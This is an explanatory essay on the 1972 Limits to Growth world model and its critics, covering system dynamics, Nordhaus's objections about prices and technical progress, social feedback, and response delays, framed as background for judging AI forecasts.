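# The Limits to Growth model, its missing human responses, and what they mean for AI forecasts

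## What the 1972 world model assumed and concluded

*The Limits to Growth* (1972), by Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), is a short book about a computer model of the world. The model traced population, industry, food, natural resources and pollution from 1900 to 2100. In every run where growth was allowed to continue, population and industry rose past the level the planet could sustain and then collapsed. The book sold millions of copies. It also drew a lasting objection that the model left out much of what people do when trouble appears, such as finding substitutes, changing prices, passing laws and altering their habits. Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) now face a similar objection, and judging it requires knowing what the original objection was aimed at in 1972.

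### From Forrester's sketch to World3

The method came from Jay Forrester, an engineer who had built early digital computers before he joined MIT's management school in 1956. Managers at General Electric could not explain why employment at their Kentucky appliance plants rose and fell in a three-year cycle. According to the System Dynamics Society's *Jay W. Forrester and the History of System Dynamics*, Forrester worked through the company's hiring and layoff rules by hand and found that the rules produced the cycle regardless of the wider economy. This approach became system dynamics, which he applied to firms and then to cities.

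In June 1970 Forrester took it to a meeting of the Club of Rome in Bern. The Club, an informal group of industrialists, scientists and officials around the Italian manager Aurelio Peccei, wanted a study of what it called the predicament of mankind. Forrester sketched a world model on the flight home and showed the members a working version in Massachusetts a few weeks later. He published the refined model, World2, in 1971.

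The Volkswagen Foundation gave the Club $200,000 according to the Club of Rome (2026), or $250,000 according to Hecox (1976), in *Limits to Growth Revisited*. Forrester handed the project to Dennis Meadows, his former doctoral student, whose team of seventeen spent about eighteen months turning World2 into a larger model, World3. World3 had more detail than World2 and behaved in much the same way. Jørgen Randers, one of the four authors, recalled in the Club of Rome's *Jorgen Randers* (2025) that the members who first heard the results, in 1971, thought the work missed the problems that mattered. Donella Meadows then wrote a version for general readers, which the team presented in Washington in March 1972.

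### A stock, two flows and two loops

Anyone who builds a system dynamics model starts with stocks and flows. A stock is a quantity that accumulates, like water in a bath, and a flow is the rate at which something enters or leaves it. Industrial capital, meaning factories, trucks and machines, is a stock. Investment adds to it and wear takes away from it:

capital next year = capital this year + investment − wear

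Both flows depend on the stock. More factories make more goods, and some of those goods are machines for new factories. This is a feedback loop, a chain of causes in which a change in a quantity comes back to increase or reduce that same quantity. Reinvestment is a positive loop because it enlarges the change. Wear is a negative loop because when there are more machines, more break down each year, which counteracts the increase.

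An example with invented numbers shows how the two loops work together. Factories worth 100 produce goods worth 30 a year. Their owners invest a third of that output in new factories, while 5 percent of the existing factories wear out. Investment adds 10 and wear removes 5, so the stock grows to 105. The next year every figure, including the gain, is 5 percent larger, so the growth is exponential. If ores become so poor that half of the original factories are needed to obtain raw materials, output for other purposes drops to 15. Investment is a third of that, or 5, which only matches wear, so growth stops. If obtaining raw materials takes more than half, factories wear out faster than they are replaced, and the stock shrinks.

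World3 has five sectors built on this pattern: population, agriculture, industry, nonrenewable resources and pollution. The columnist Brian Hayes, who translated the whole program line by line for *Computation and the Human Predicament* (American Scientist, 2012), counted about 150 equations. *Global Models, World Futures, and Public Policy* (1982), from the US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), gives about 200. In Hayes's count, only 12 equations track stocks and 21 track flows. These are bookkeeping and hard to get badly wrong, since a population can change only through births and deaths. The rest are auxiliary equations, which link one sector to another and draw on more than 400 constants, table entries and starting values that somebody had to choose.

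Some of those choices were close to guesses. Meadows and colleagues had few data on how pollution shortens lives, so they drew several plausible curves and checked that the choice among them did not change the general shape of the results. They settled on one in which ten times the 1970 level of pollution does almost no harm and a hundred times does great harm. World3 also has only one population, one resource that stands for every ore and fuel, and one class of pollutant, and it leaves out countries and politics.

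World3 includes some human responses, so the common charge that it contains none is too strong. In the model, families want fewer children as incomes rise, after a delay of a generation or two, and capital moves into farming when food runs short. Modellers use the term "reaction function" for a rule like this, which ties an actor's decisions to what the actor observes. But *The Limits to Growth* took these rules from past behaviour and held them fixed to the end of the twenty-first century, under conditions that nobody had experienced.

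### The standard run, and what happens with twice the resources

In their baseline run, Meadows and colleagues assumed that the world would keep working as it had since 1900. Population rises from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 3.5 billion in 1970, roughly as it did in reality. Industrial output, food and services per person grow exponentially. In 1970 about 95 percent of the original resources are still in the ground, enough for 250 years at that year's rate of use.

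But the rate of use rises as industry grows, and the reserve falls steeply. As the good mines run out, more capital goes into obtaining materials and less remains for new factories, until investment no longer replaces what wears out. The industrial base then shrinks. Farming and medical care decline with it, because they have come to depend on fertiliser, pesticides, equipment and energy from industry. Population keeps rising for a while, since the parents of the next generation are already alive and habits change slowly. Then lack of food and medical care raises the death rate, and population falls. The authors declined to date these events, beyond claiming that growth ends well before 2100.

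The Limits to Growth also reports a model run with doubled resources. Industry grew for longer and produced more waste than the environment could absorb. The death rate jumped because of pollution and lack of food, and resources were still severely depleted. Doubling the reserve adds relatively little time when consumption keeps growing. If consumption grows at 4 percent a year, for example, a supply that would last 250 years at a constant rate lasts about 60, and a supply twice as large lasts about 76.

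*Counterintuitive Behavior of Social Systems* had already described the same shift in Forrester's World2 model. When Forrester cut resource use by 75 percent from 1970 onward, population peaked in 2030 and fell to a sixth of its peak within twenty years, a far worse outcome than the gradual decline in his baseline. Randers has since moved some way toward that view of the danger. He told the Club of Rome that in 1972 he had thought resource scarcity was the main problem, that by 2000 he saw it was climate change, and that the world will not run out of minerals.

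The MIT team went on adding remedies, one on top of another:

| Change to the model | What ended growth |
|---|---|
| None (standard run) | Resource depletion |
| Resources doubled | Pollution |
| Also, resource use per unit of output cut to a quarter | Pollution |
| Also, pollution per unit of output cut to a quarter | Food shortage, as farmland ran out |
| Also, crop yields doubled | Pollution |
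| Perfect birth control in place of the higher yields | Food shortage, about 20 years later than without it |
| Higher yields and perfect birth control together | Soil loss, resource depletion and pollution at once |

The remedies were generous for 1972, but the model applies each one only once, as a fixed multiple, while industry grows by a percentage every year. In the run with doubled yields, industrial output soon quadruples, which cancels the fourfold cut in pollution per unit. A one-time improvement can only delay the effects of exponential growth. Economists, who think of substitution and invention as continuous and driven by prices, focused on this feature.

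The model collapses rather than levelling off because of delays. A newborn takes about fifteen years to become a possible parent, some carcinogens take up to twenty years to show their effects, and moving capital from steelmaking to farming takes time. Because signals or responses arrive late, population and industry grow past a sustainable level, which is called overshoot. Meadows and colleagues compared this to driving a car blindfolded on a passenger's instructions, where a lag that is harmless at walking pace becomes deadly as the car speeds up. This part of the argument holds even if many of the model's 400 constants are in doubt, because it requires only fast growth, a limit and a slow response. Separate evidence is needed to establish how slow the response really is.

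### The run that does not collapse

The authors did find a way out, and it required them to stop growth on purpose. Holding population constant was not enough by itself, because industry went on to exhaust the resources. Holding both population and capital constant worked for a time, until resource shortages cut into output. A lasting result took seven policies together, all of them starting in 1975 except the limit on capital:

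- Hold births equal to deaths, and from 1990 hold investment equal to wear.
- Cut resource use per unit of industrial output to a quarter of its 1970 level.
- Shift spending from factory goods to services such as education and health.
- Cut pollution per unit of industrial and farm output to a quarter.
- Put capital into food even where it does not pay, so that everyone has enough.
- Use farm capital to keep the soil fertile.
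- Make buildings and machines last longer.

In this stabilised run, world population settles slightly above its early-1970s level, with more than twice the food per person of 1970 and an average income about half that of the United States at the time. The Limits to Growth acknowledges that no government could freeze population in a single year. According to OTA, in a softer version where couples have perfect birth control and want two children on average, population levels off at about 6 billion around 2050. If the same policies start in 2000 instead, the stable state does not last. During the 25-year delay, the world uses about as many resources as it would have used in the 125 years after 1975 if the policies had started then.

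*The Limits to Growth and Cold War Political Economy* (2026) treats this pattern as a value judgement built into the scenarios, since every path with growth, capitalist or socialist, ends in collapse and only joint stabilisation avoids it. That seems only partly right, because the modellers did run the alternatives and anyone could check them. But since the model assumed fixed limits, exponential growth and one-time technological improvements, it is hard to see how the runs could have ended differently.

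In the stabilised run, the modellers choose all seven policies and the year each one starts. The policies are therefore exogenous, meaning they are set from outside the model, while resource depletion is endogenous, meaning the model calculates it. As a result, problems in World3 can grow without limit and never cause a government to act. Forrester did worry about how people would respond in his own version of the model. The stabilised run in his *Counterintuitive Behavior of Social Systems (Part II)* cut the normal rates of investment by 40 percent, births and pollution by 50 percent, and food production by 20 percent, among other changes. He thought people might need more years of argument to accept these changes than they had left.

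### The condition and the blunter sentences

*The Limits to Growth* states in the caption to its standard run, which OTA reprinted, that the run assumes "no major change in the physical, economic, or social relationships" that have governed the world's development. Elsewhere it insists that "none of these computer outputs is a prediction". Read this way, the standard run is a conditional projection of what would happen if the stated conditions held, and a reader can expect those conditions to fail without disagreeing with it.

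But the book does not always read this way. Its first numbered conclusion is that the world will reach its limits within a hundred years if present growth trends continue unchanged. The next sentence omits the condition: "The most probable result will be a rather sudden and uncontrollable decline" in population and industrial capacity. A generous reader would assume the condition still applies, but even then "probable" is an odd word for a result from World3, which contains no probabilities. Hayes, who thought the message worth hearing, concluded in American Scientist that the model was more a polemical tool than a scientific instrument, and he pointed to the blunt statements alongside the disclaimers.

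The most damaging passage comes from Meadows and colleagues themselves. They observed that people had formed their present habits during a long period of growth and would greatly revise them once income and population began to fall. They could not imagine what the new behaviour would be or how fast it would come, so they left it out of the model. They therefore considered each graph valid only up to the point where growth ends and collapse begins, which excludes the collapse that nearly everyone remembers.

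The remaining claim is that growth will overshoot the limits before anyone reacts in time. This claim too depends on what people do, but at an earlier stage, while the signs of trouble are still mounting. The sponsors plainly hoped that people would act, since their commentary at the back of the book describes its purpose as giving warnings so that the crises would not take place. If people heeded the warnings and prevented the crises, the book's graph of overshoot would turn out to be wrong.

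Critics were therefore objecting to a model in which growth feeds on itself, while people follow curves from the past or change course only when the modeller intervenes. Forecasts of AI often centre on a positive feedback loop too. AI systems do part of the research that improves AI, and income from AI pays for more compute, the computing power used to train and run the systems. Do these forecasts share the fault that critics found in World3?

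## The objection that substitutes and prices were left out

Economists thought World3 was obviously flawed because it left out substitutes and prices. If industry in a model runs short of metal but keeps using it as before, the model will collapse whatever happens in the real world. The same objection could be made to an AI forecast in which a shortage of chips or power stops progress. But the original objection was weaker in some respects than the economists believed.

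### The argument and its doubtful premise

The argument runs as follows:

1. When a resource that somebody owns becomes scarce, its price rises.
2. A higher price leads buyers to use less of the resource, recycle it or switch to something plentiful, and it raises the profit from inventing a replacement.
3. Quite apart from scarcity, industry has for at least a century got more output each year from the same inputs.
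4. The world models contain neither prices nor continuing technical progress.
5. So the collapse follows from what the modellers left out, and tells us nothing about the world.

William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who later won a Nobel prize for his work on climate change, pressed this objection hardest. His 1973 paper in the *Economic Journal*, *World Dynamics: Measurement Without Data*, attacked Forrester's World2. In *On Growth*, the Dutch journalist Oltmans (1974) quotes him complaining that when resources run out in Forrester's book, prices do not go up and firms do not economise or recycle, as if people were "dumb lemmings". The model also left out inventions such as computers and better engines, yet the studies Nordhaus relied on had found output per unit of input rising by 1.5 to 3 percent a year over the previous century. Gordon (1976), an economist at the research institute Resources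 for the Future, thought the matter more or less closed, and called the MIT study "defective in its neglect of prices as an allocator of scarce resources".

The claim that the MIT team's model, World3, has no prices and no progress is doubtful. The team accepted that engineers invent things, and the model includes some technology. It also includes something like a price, since poorer ores take more capital to extract. The thirty-year update of *The Limits to Growth* lists health care, birth control, better farming, and the discovery and substitution of resources as already included in the 1972 model. MacNeil (2025), in *Modelling innovation as toxic (techno-economic) positivity*, a history of the dispute, quotes that list and concludes that the charge that technology had been left out was exaggerated.

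World3 does lack a response to rising costs. As ores get poorer, industry pays more for them, but the curve linking resource use to output does not change. In *Lethal Model 2*, Nordhaus (1992) examined the computer program behind *Beyond the Limits*, the sequel the MIT team published that year. He found that the modellers had allowed capital to flow into pollution control and had lowered the resource curve, because the world had in fact been using less material per unit of output. Both changes partly address the economists' objection, but the modellers lowered the curve by hand, and it still does not respond to rising costs within the model.

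### Adding technology to the models

In *Science* in August 1972, Robert Boyd published a test of World2 in which he added a stock called technology. As technology grew, it reduced resource use and pollution and raised food output. With settings that a technological optimist would choose, the collapse disappeared and people ended up well off. Boyd concluded that World2 produces collapse or prosperity depending on what its user already believes about technology, so it cannot be used to show whether the optimists are right. In a 1975 RAND Corporation paper, *On Accuracy, Precision and the Real World*, Allen examined two modified versions of the world model and found that Forrester and Meadows had overstated its value as a guide to policy.

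Chauncey Starr and Richard Rudman, also in *Science*, went further in 1973 and argued that technology had itself grown exponentially. A forecaster who extended the exponential growth of population and industry for another century would then need a reason to hold technology constant. In Forrester's terms, they wanted technology to have its own positive feedback loop.

The longest reply came from the Science Policy Research Unit at the University of Sussex. Dennis and Donella Meadows gave the unit their technical reports on a visit in July 1972. Within a year, thirteen researchers had produced a book of criticism, better known by the title of its foreign edition, *Models of Doom*. Christopher Freeman wrote in the introduction that "technical changes are at the heart of our differences". The group reran the MIT model with technical progress that continued every year, whereas the MIT team had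 allowed a one-time improvement or none. Continuing progress in farming alone pushed the physical limits past 2100, where the model stops. Adding it in every sector had, in Freeman's words, "the effect of indefinitely postponing the catastrophes".

An invented example shows why the form of the assumption matters so much. If industry grows by 4 percent a year, growth cancels a one-time 75 percent cut in pollution per unit of output in about 35 years. A steady improvement of 2 percent a year takes about 70 years to match that cut and does better from then on, but pollution still rises. Pollution stays level only if pollution per unit falls about as fast as industry grows, for as long as industry grows. "Indefinitely" is therefore a strong claim, and the Sussex result depends on the rates of improvement and growth as much as on the idea of continuous progress.

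The MIT team said much the same in the reply that *Models of Doom* printed. They wrote that it was no surprise that exponential growth becomes possible once somebody puts "exponential technologies" into the model. They regarded technology as "socially determined, discontinuous, infinitely varied, and delayed", and objected to treating it as free of cost and side effects. The team thought recycling, pollution control and protection against soil erosion were not established enough in 1972 to assume that everyone who could afford them would adopt them. They therefore included these measures in the program as switches that the user could turn on in any year. *The Limits to Growth* had already called technological optimism "the most common and the most dangerous reaction" to its findings, in a passage that Hecox reprints.

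This is a good reply to the Sussex curve but a poor defence of the MIT one. If technology arrives late and costs money, a modeller can give it a delay and a price without assuming that it arrives once and then stops. The Sussex group admitted that some of its changes could be called over-optimistic, and its examples now look optimistic too. It thought it reasonable to expect a breakthrough in fusion power within thirty years, but MacNeil notes that more than fifty years later there was still no workable fusion power. Gordon warned against extending a growth rate too far. At the rate of the early 1970s, average world income would rise from about $900 a head to more than $9 million by 2276.

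Later data support the critics on timing. Cambridge Network's *Innovations delay population collapse* describes a recalibration of World3 by Aled Jones of Anglia Ruskin University and other researchers. Crop yields had risen more than the original model allowed, capital had become more productive, and the world had spent more on controlling pollution. Jones called some of the original assumptions too pessimistic. The recalibrated model still had limits, but it reached them later.

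### What Nordhaus got wrong about births

Nordhaus's 1973 paper also had a weak spot. He first attacked Forrester's assumption about population. He told Oltmans that people in Forrester's model have larger families as they grow richer, when nearly every study had found the opposite. In his simplified version of the model, correcting this one assumption was enough to change the outcome from misery to unprecedented affluence.

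Forrester, Gilbert Low and Nathaniel Mass replied in *Policy Sciences* in 1974 that Nordhaus had misread the model. They said he had compared the population equation in isolation with data from real countries, although in the full model several influences on births and deaths change at once. When these influences change together, population growth slows as living standards rise, roughly as it does in the data. In his own interview with Oltmans, Forrester said that most reviews of his book rested on misunderstanding or on unwillingness to face the issues.

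The modellers seem to have been right on this point, and certainly were for World3, where families want fewer children as incomes rise. Their defenders still bring the episode up. An essay on the website Resilience cites it as proof that Nordhaus "had understood nothing" about complex systems, and adds that economists are trained to expect smooth, gradual change where real systems sometimes crash. But Nordhaus's complaints about invention and prices have to be judged separately, because the model still lacks the missing technology even if he misread its population equation.

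### How fast technology has to improve

When Oltmans suggested that technology might be growing too slowly to keep up, Nordhaus admitted that nobody knew for sure how fast it had to grow. In 1992 he calculated a critical rate, using a model simple enough to solve by hand.

Output in this model depends on labour, capital, land and natural resources, and on the level of technology. Each input has a share, which is the percentage by which output rises when that input alone rises by 1 percent. Nordhaus put labour's share at 0.6, capital's at 0.2, and those of land and resources at 0.1 each. The amount of land never changes. Capital grows in step with output. Each year the economy uses up a fixed fraction of whatever resources remain, so the flow of resources shrinks at that same rate, the depletion rate. Output per head then grows if

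technical progress > (1 − labour share − capital share) × population growth + resource share × depletion rate

There are two drags on the right-hand side. One comes from more people working with the same land and the same resources, so that each extra worker adds less than the one before. The other comes from the shrinking flow of resources. With population growing at 1 percent a year and depletion at 0.5 percent, the sum is

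0.2 × 1% + 0.1 × 0.5% = 0.25% a year

In the rich countries, technical progress had historically run at 1 to 2 percent a year, at least four times what the model requires.

With these shares, output per head grows at the rate of technical progress minus 0.25 percent, all divided by 0.8, so it falls if progress is below the threshold. With no progress, it falls by 0.3 percent a year and is about a quarter lower after a century. With progress of 1 percent a year, it multiplies by two and a half over the century, and at 2 percent by nearly nine. Nordhaus took the MIT models to assume no continuing technical progress, so he thought their assumptions had determined the outcome before the models were run.

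The depletion rate hardly affects the threshold. If the economy used up its resources ten times as fast, the threshold would rise only to 0.7 percent. A depletion rate of 0.5 percent is close to World3's starting point, where the 1970 reserve would last 250 years at the 1970 rate of use, but resource use in World3 climbs with industry, while in Nordhaus's model it falls smoothly from the first year. The resource share matters far more, and Nordhaus openly assumed that it stays at 0.1 however scarce resources become.

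### Elasticity and the four lethal conditions

Whether the share stays constant depends on the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage by which producers change the ratio of two inputs when the inputs' relative price changes by 1 percent. When the elasticity is high, producers can easily replace one input with the other.

A hypothetical workshop makes one unit of goods from one unit each of machinery and metal, which are equally important. Then its metal supply falls to a quarter of a unit. If the elasticity is exactly one, the workshop can restore its old output with four times as much machinery. If the elasticity is one half, four times the machinery restores output only to 0.47, and no amount of machinery can raise it above 0.5. Nordhaus calls an input "essential" when the elasticity is below one, because each unit of output then needs some minimum amount of it. As an essential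 input gets scarcer, its share rises towards one, and eventually output grows or shrinks with that input alone.

His threshold calculation uses a Cobb-Douglas production function, a standard formula in which the elasticity is always one and the shares never change. So when he reversed the MIT result, he had both added technical progress and assumed that no input is essential.

Earlier in the same paper, he had shown what happens without those assumptions. He listed four "lethal conditions", any one of which leads to stagnation or decline if technology does not improve. He thought the MIT model met all four, though it is doubtful that it met the one on population, for the reason already given.

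| Lethal condition | Where it leads | What doubling the resources does |
|---|---|---|
| Natural resources are essential | Output shrinks as fast as the flow of resources | Raises the starting level and leaves the rate of decline alone |
| Land is essential for food | Output stops growing, and output per head falls as fast as population rises | Adds no land |
| Population grows when incomes rise | Incomes sink to subsistence; if resources are essential too, population dwindles to extinction | Supports more people at subsistence for a while |
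| Output always brings a lasting pollutant, with catastrophe above some level | Output can never pass a fixed ceiling | Leaves the ceiling where it was |

This is why the MIT team's run with doubled resources looked ominous but proved little. In Nordhaus's small model without technical progress, doubling the resource stock makes output about 9 percent higher in any given year than it would otherwise have been. Output still declines at the old rate, which wipes out the gain in 28 years. Doubling the stock doesn't change the assumptions about substitution, land, family size or pollution. Nordhaus compared the modellers to a conjuror who puts dead bunnies into a hat and pulls out dead rabbits, because their assumptions already contained the collapse.

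Nordhaus gave a formula for the pollution ceiling. The highest sustainable output equals the rate at which nature removes the pollutant, times the catastrophic level, divided by the pollution from each unit of output. He applied it to carbon dioxide. Suppose that doubling its concentration, which would add about 600 billion tons of carbon to the air, would be catastrophic. About two-thirds of each year's emissions stay in the air, for around 120 years. The world could then emit about 7.5 billion tons a year forever, a quarter more than it was emitting in 1992. Unless industry learned to produce more with less carbon, world output could not rise much above its 1992 level. Nordhaus added that nobody had shown these premises to be realistic.

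His own inequality shows that the threshold depends heavily on the elasticity. If resources are essential and have become so scarce that their share is close to one, the shares of labour and capital are close to zero. With the same population growth and depletion rate, the threshold then rises from 0.25 percent to 1.5 percent a year, in the middle of the historical range for technical progress. The low figure therefore requires an elasticity of at least one for every important resource over a century or more. Progress aimed at saving the scarce resource would lower the threshold again, but someone would have to show that progress takes that direction.

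### A dispute about facts

Nordhaus conceded that critics would have gone too far if they had claimed that the pessimistic scenario could not happen. Even perfect markets would fail under any of the lethal conditions, he wrote: "A price system can signal absolute scarcity but cannot prevent it." How easily capital and labour replace resources, how fast technology improves and how families respond to income are questions of fact that no model can settle in advance. Gordon had conceded less. He thought it beyond argument that ultimate limits exist, but he called the claim that strict physical limits were close "unproven and unprovable" and saw no global ones in the foreseeable future.

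If depletion were outweighing better mining methods, output per hour should have been falling, and by 1992 some data were available to check this. In American iron mining, output per hour rose by 4.3 percent a year between 1973 and 1989. It rose by 6 percent in copper and 3.4 percent in coal, compared with 0.7 percent for business outside farming as a whole. For these minerals, better methods easily outweighed poorer ores. In oil and gas, though, output per hour fell by 3.5 percent a year, and the surveys Nordhaus consulted attributed part of the general slowdown in American productivity to depletion. These figures cover only labour, in one country over sixteen years, but they suggest that some resources can become easier to obtain while others become harder, a difference World3 leaves out by treating resources as a single stock.

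Food gives a simpler check. In the baseline run of *Beyond the Limits*, food per person peaks in 1994 and falls by 40 percent over the next three decades. Those decades have passed, and the world now grows more food per person than it did in 1994. The run assumed no major change of policy, but farmers can plant better seed without one. Ordinary substitution and invention seem to have done here what the economists said they would.

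### What prices do not cover

At the height of the quarrel, Nordhaus told Oltmans that he was fairly relaxed about coal, ores and oil, because their prices rise as they grow scarce. But he did not expect the price system to protect clean air and clean water, because nobody owns them or can charge for their use.

By 1992 he thought that if growth did meet a limit, the cause would more likely be pollution than a shortage of mineral resources. Wastes might outgrow the planet's capacity to absorb them, until cleaning up became ruinously expensive. Or the remedies might be cheap, but governments might lack the will or skill to apply them. Economists had long recommended taxes on pollution, or permits that firms could buy and sell. Legislators had shown little interest, and the regulations they did pass had often cost far more than necessary.

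Substitution can make matters worse. In case fusion power came late, the Sussex group had a fallback in what it called "nonconventional hydrocarbons", and its book has a page and a half on the oil sands of Alberta, the heavy oil of Venezuela, oil shale, and fuels made from coal. As the economists describe, when oil becomes scarce, its price rises until such sources are worth exploiting. This relieves the shortage but puts carbon into the air. When the MIT team doubled the resources in World3, the model produced much the same sequence and collapsed from pollution.

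The economists' objection is therefore strong against the standard run, where resource depletion brings industry down, and much weaker against the runs that end in pollution. A higher price for oil does not make anyone pay for damage to the atmosphere. A government has to tax the damage or forbid it, and Nordhaus also complained to Oltmans that the model had no political system that could do either.

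## The objection that people and governments would act

Prices can rise without anyone deciding that they should, but a tax on smoke needs a legislature to pass it, and a lasting fall in births needs millions of couples to want smaller families. Meadows and colleagues drew a similar line between technology and society, defining a technical solution as one that requires new techniques and almost no change in human values. They thought the nuclear arms race, racial tension and unemployment had no such solution. Critics could accept all of this and still ask why nobody in the model changes the law. By 1976, Hecox found, many of them considered human response the most important thing missing from World3. Later writers on forecasting call this kind of omission sleepwalk bias.

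Forrester openly acknowledged in his book on World2 that he had made no allowance for the new aspirations and values that might follow once people widely recognised their predicament.

### Writing a reaction into World2

In World2, hardship affects people largely by raising the death rate. *Computational modelling and sustainable development* (Dawes, 2023) reproduces one of Forrester's curves, in which a multiplier on the death rate rises to two or even three as the material standard of living falls below its 1970 level. Other multipliers work the same way for pollution, hunger and crowding.

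In August 1972 three Dutch researchers, Oerlemans, Tellings and de Vries, published a version of World2 in *Nature* with what they called social feedback. Society reacts to the state of the world during the run, so the modeller does not have to change policies by hand. This made the outlook much less bleak, and they subtitled the paper *Social Feedback May Give Hope for the Future*. According to Hecox, the press widely reported the result as a flaw in the MIT models.

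An invented example shows how this kind of feedback can prevent collapse. Industry grows by 4 percent a year, and pollution grows with it from a level of 1. If nobody reacts, pollution reaches the dangerous level of 10 in 59 years. But suppose that people begin to complain when it reaches 3, that governments take twenty years to pass and enforce rules, and that pollution per unit of output then falls by 6 percent a year. Pollution peaks at about 6.6 and then declines by about 2 percent a year. Industry still grows exponentially and the dangerous level is still 10, but there is no collapse, at least for as long as engineers can keep cutting pollution per unit of output by 6 percent a year.

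These results depend on assumed numbers. In 1972 nobody had measured how strongly or how soon whole societies react to pollution, so a modeller who added social feedback had to choose its strength, much as Boyd had to choose his rate of technical progress. The Dutch result does show that the collapse in World2 depends on leaving such a reaction out, which is a real point against Forrester, but it gives no reason to think that actual governments would react as the modified model does.

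Dawes suggests that the modellers left politics out partly because system dynamics suits measurable quantities that vary smoothly, such as the food supply. It is harder to write an equation for social unrest or for how democratic a government is, and some facts are simply yes or no, such as whether a country has nuclear weapons or has banned a chemical. Dawes thinks the debate over the following decades might have gone differently if the models had made more room for social norms and for the question of who has to act.

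### Jahoda on purposeful adaptation

The social psychologist Marie Jahoda wrote the postscript on social change in the Sussex group's *Models of Doom*. She argued that there was no historical example of a sudden break in the physical attributes of the world, whereas people have often changed their conduct abruptly. People adapt on purpose, and they can alter the course of events dramatically when they find social constraints intolerable, when their hopes go unfulfilled, or when they lose confidence in their rulers. Jahoda, as quoted by Hecox, considered human inventiveness in social arrangements "without limits, even if not without hazards". She therefore saw no sense in talking about exponential growth in a finite world.

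This is a good argument against treating habits as constants for 130 years. The Club of Rome moved partly towards this view. It later sponsored an inquiry into human goals, and the philosopher Ervin Laszlo said in Time's *Club of Rome Revisited* that the materialistic growth ethic "is not an immutable expression of human nature".

But Jahoda's argument does much less to show that the change will come in time, or that it will help. People feel intolerable constraints, unfulfilled hopes and lost confidence after conditions have got worse. They can also adapt on purpose and do it badly. The managers whose hiring cycles Forrester studied were adapting, but they reacted too late or too vigorously to changes in sales, as American Scientist describes. If human conduct is as unpredictable as Jahoda thought, a forecaster can't count on a timely rescue any more than on a collapse.

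Some critics saw the institutions themselves as the danger. The economist Carl Kaysen, quoted in The New York Review of Books, argued that social, political and economic limits to growth matter more than physical ones. Dennis Gabor, a physicist who led a group of technological optimists on a later study for the Club, was reaching a similar conclusion, that political and social limits would cause trouble long before physical ones. Anyone who sees governments as the main limit needs some further reason to expect them to act on pollution or births.

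### Local smoke and national shortages

Marstrand and Sinclair, the Sussex critics of World3's pollution sector, also argued that real pollution is concentrated near its source, whereas World3 treats it as a single global stock. People who live beside a smelter start coughing when the world average has barely risen. They complain, officials respond, and the new rules create a market for cleaner equipment. Growth may even help, because richer people value clean surroundings more. Marstrand and Sinclair thought the single global stock drew attention away from urgent problems that people could still solve and towards "an imaginary race against time".

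Meadows and colleagues doubted that the world could cut pollution per unit of output below a quarter of its 1970 level, because the last portions cost too much to remove. At a beet sugar plant, removing a pound of organic waste cost less than $1 up to a 30 percent reduction, but $60 at a 95 percent reduction. In one American city, cutting sulphur dioxide by 42 percent, along with a larger cut in soot, would cost $7.5 million. Raising the sulphur dioxide cut to 48 percent would increase the total to $26 million.

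The history of sulphur pollution favours the critics. American emissions of sulphur dioxide have fallen by more than 90 percent since 1970, while the economy has grown several times over. Congress passed the Clean Air Act in 1970 and added a market in emission permits in 1990, and power companies installed scrubbers and switched to low-sulphur coal and later to gas. This is roughly the sequence the critics described. It works best when those harmed by the pollution can vote out the officials who allow it. Britain dealt with some of its local smoke by building taller chimneys, and part of the sulphur fell on lakes in Scandinavia, where people had no vote over British policy.

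John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", extended the point to whole countries in a short note on the book, dated October 1973. He had little quarrel with the simulations. Their conclusions followed from the assumptions, and he thought somebody could probably show this mathematically, without a computer. He complained, among other things, that the modellers ran a single simulation for the entire globe. Shortages of food, energy or raw materials strike particular countries at particular times, he wrote, and those countries will then have to do something about them.

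McCarthy's main complaint was about demand. In the model, owners reinvest a fixed share of output in new factories, which suits an economy where people always want more than industry can make. McCarthy thought every country was in that position in 1973 but would leave it once people had enough. He compared telling the world to halt growth now to telling a hungry man to put down his soup because ten more hours of eating would kill him, when the man will stop once he is full.

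The claim that the model makes no attempt to represent demand is slightly overstated. In World3, the use of materials per person rises steeply with income, then flattens near the American level, about seven times the 1970 world average, because the rich spend their extra income on services. But industrial investment never slows in response to people having enough, so most of the complaint is right. The soup analogy is weaker than it looks, because a diner feels full within minutes and harms only himself by overeating, while a factory owner may never feel the effects of his waste, which may make someone else ill twenty years later.

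The Club of Rome's next world model partly addressed the complaint that the first had treated the world as a single unit. *Mankind at the Turning Point* (1974), by Mihajlo Mesarovic and Eduard Pestel, divided the world into ten regions and let officials test policies on the model. *Time* reported that West Germany used it to find out how to move some industry to poorer countries without harming its own economy. Officials still had to supply the policy decisions from outside the model.

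### How much a quantity grows while people respond

The modellers' best reply to all these critics was that the response would come too late. Meadows and colleagues granted that societies change, but thought that political and social institutions change slowly and "almost never change in anticipation of a social need". Meanwhile, growth was leaving less time to respond. The world took more than a century to grow from one billion people to two, thirty years to add the third billion, and less than twenty to add the fourth. Even wise governments would face some delays, since a population can keep growing for as long as seventy years after couples start having fewer than two children on average.

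A worked example gives the size of the problem. At 7 percent a year, about the rate at which world industry was growing in the mid-1960s, a quantity doubles in ten years. Suppose the response delay, from the first sign of a problem to the moment when action takes effect, is twenty years. The quantity doubles twice in that time, so it is four times as large when the action bites as it was when the sign appeared. In general,

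growth during the delay = (1 + growth rate)^(years of delay)

| Growth per year | 10-year delay | 20-year delay | 40-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1 times | 1.2 times | 1.5 times |
| 2% | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 2.2 times |
| 4% | 1.5 times | 2.2 times | 4.8 times |
| 7% | 2.0 times | 3.9 times | 15 times |

A society with a twenty-year delay and 7 percent growth therefore has to start acting before the quantity reaches a quarter of the dangerous level, when warnings still seem foolish. Donella Meadows taught this with a riddle, which appears in Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *Dire Warning*. A water lily doubles in size every day and will cover a pond in thirty days. It covers half the pond on the twenty-ninth day, so an owner who waits until then has one day left. If the owner needs three days to organise the clearing, the work has to begin when the lily covers only an eighth of the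 pond.

The same arithmetic worsens the outcome of the earlier pollution example. Suppose industry grows by 7 percent a year instead of 4, while people complain at the same point and the laws are as strict and arrive as quickly as before. Pollution then rises from 3 to 11.6 during the twenty years that governments need, passing the dangerous level of 10. After that, the annual 6 percent cut is too small to offset the growth, so pollution keeps rising.

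Hecox observed in 1976 that the critics had given no grounds for ignoring what he called the recognition lag, the time before a society notices a problem whose worst effects lie in the future. That seems a little unfair to Marstrand and Sinclair, since local pollution helps people notice a problem early. Their argument supports a shorter lag for smoke and sewage, but not for a gas that has no smell and spreads evenly around the globe.

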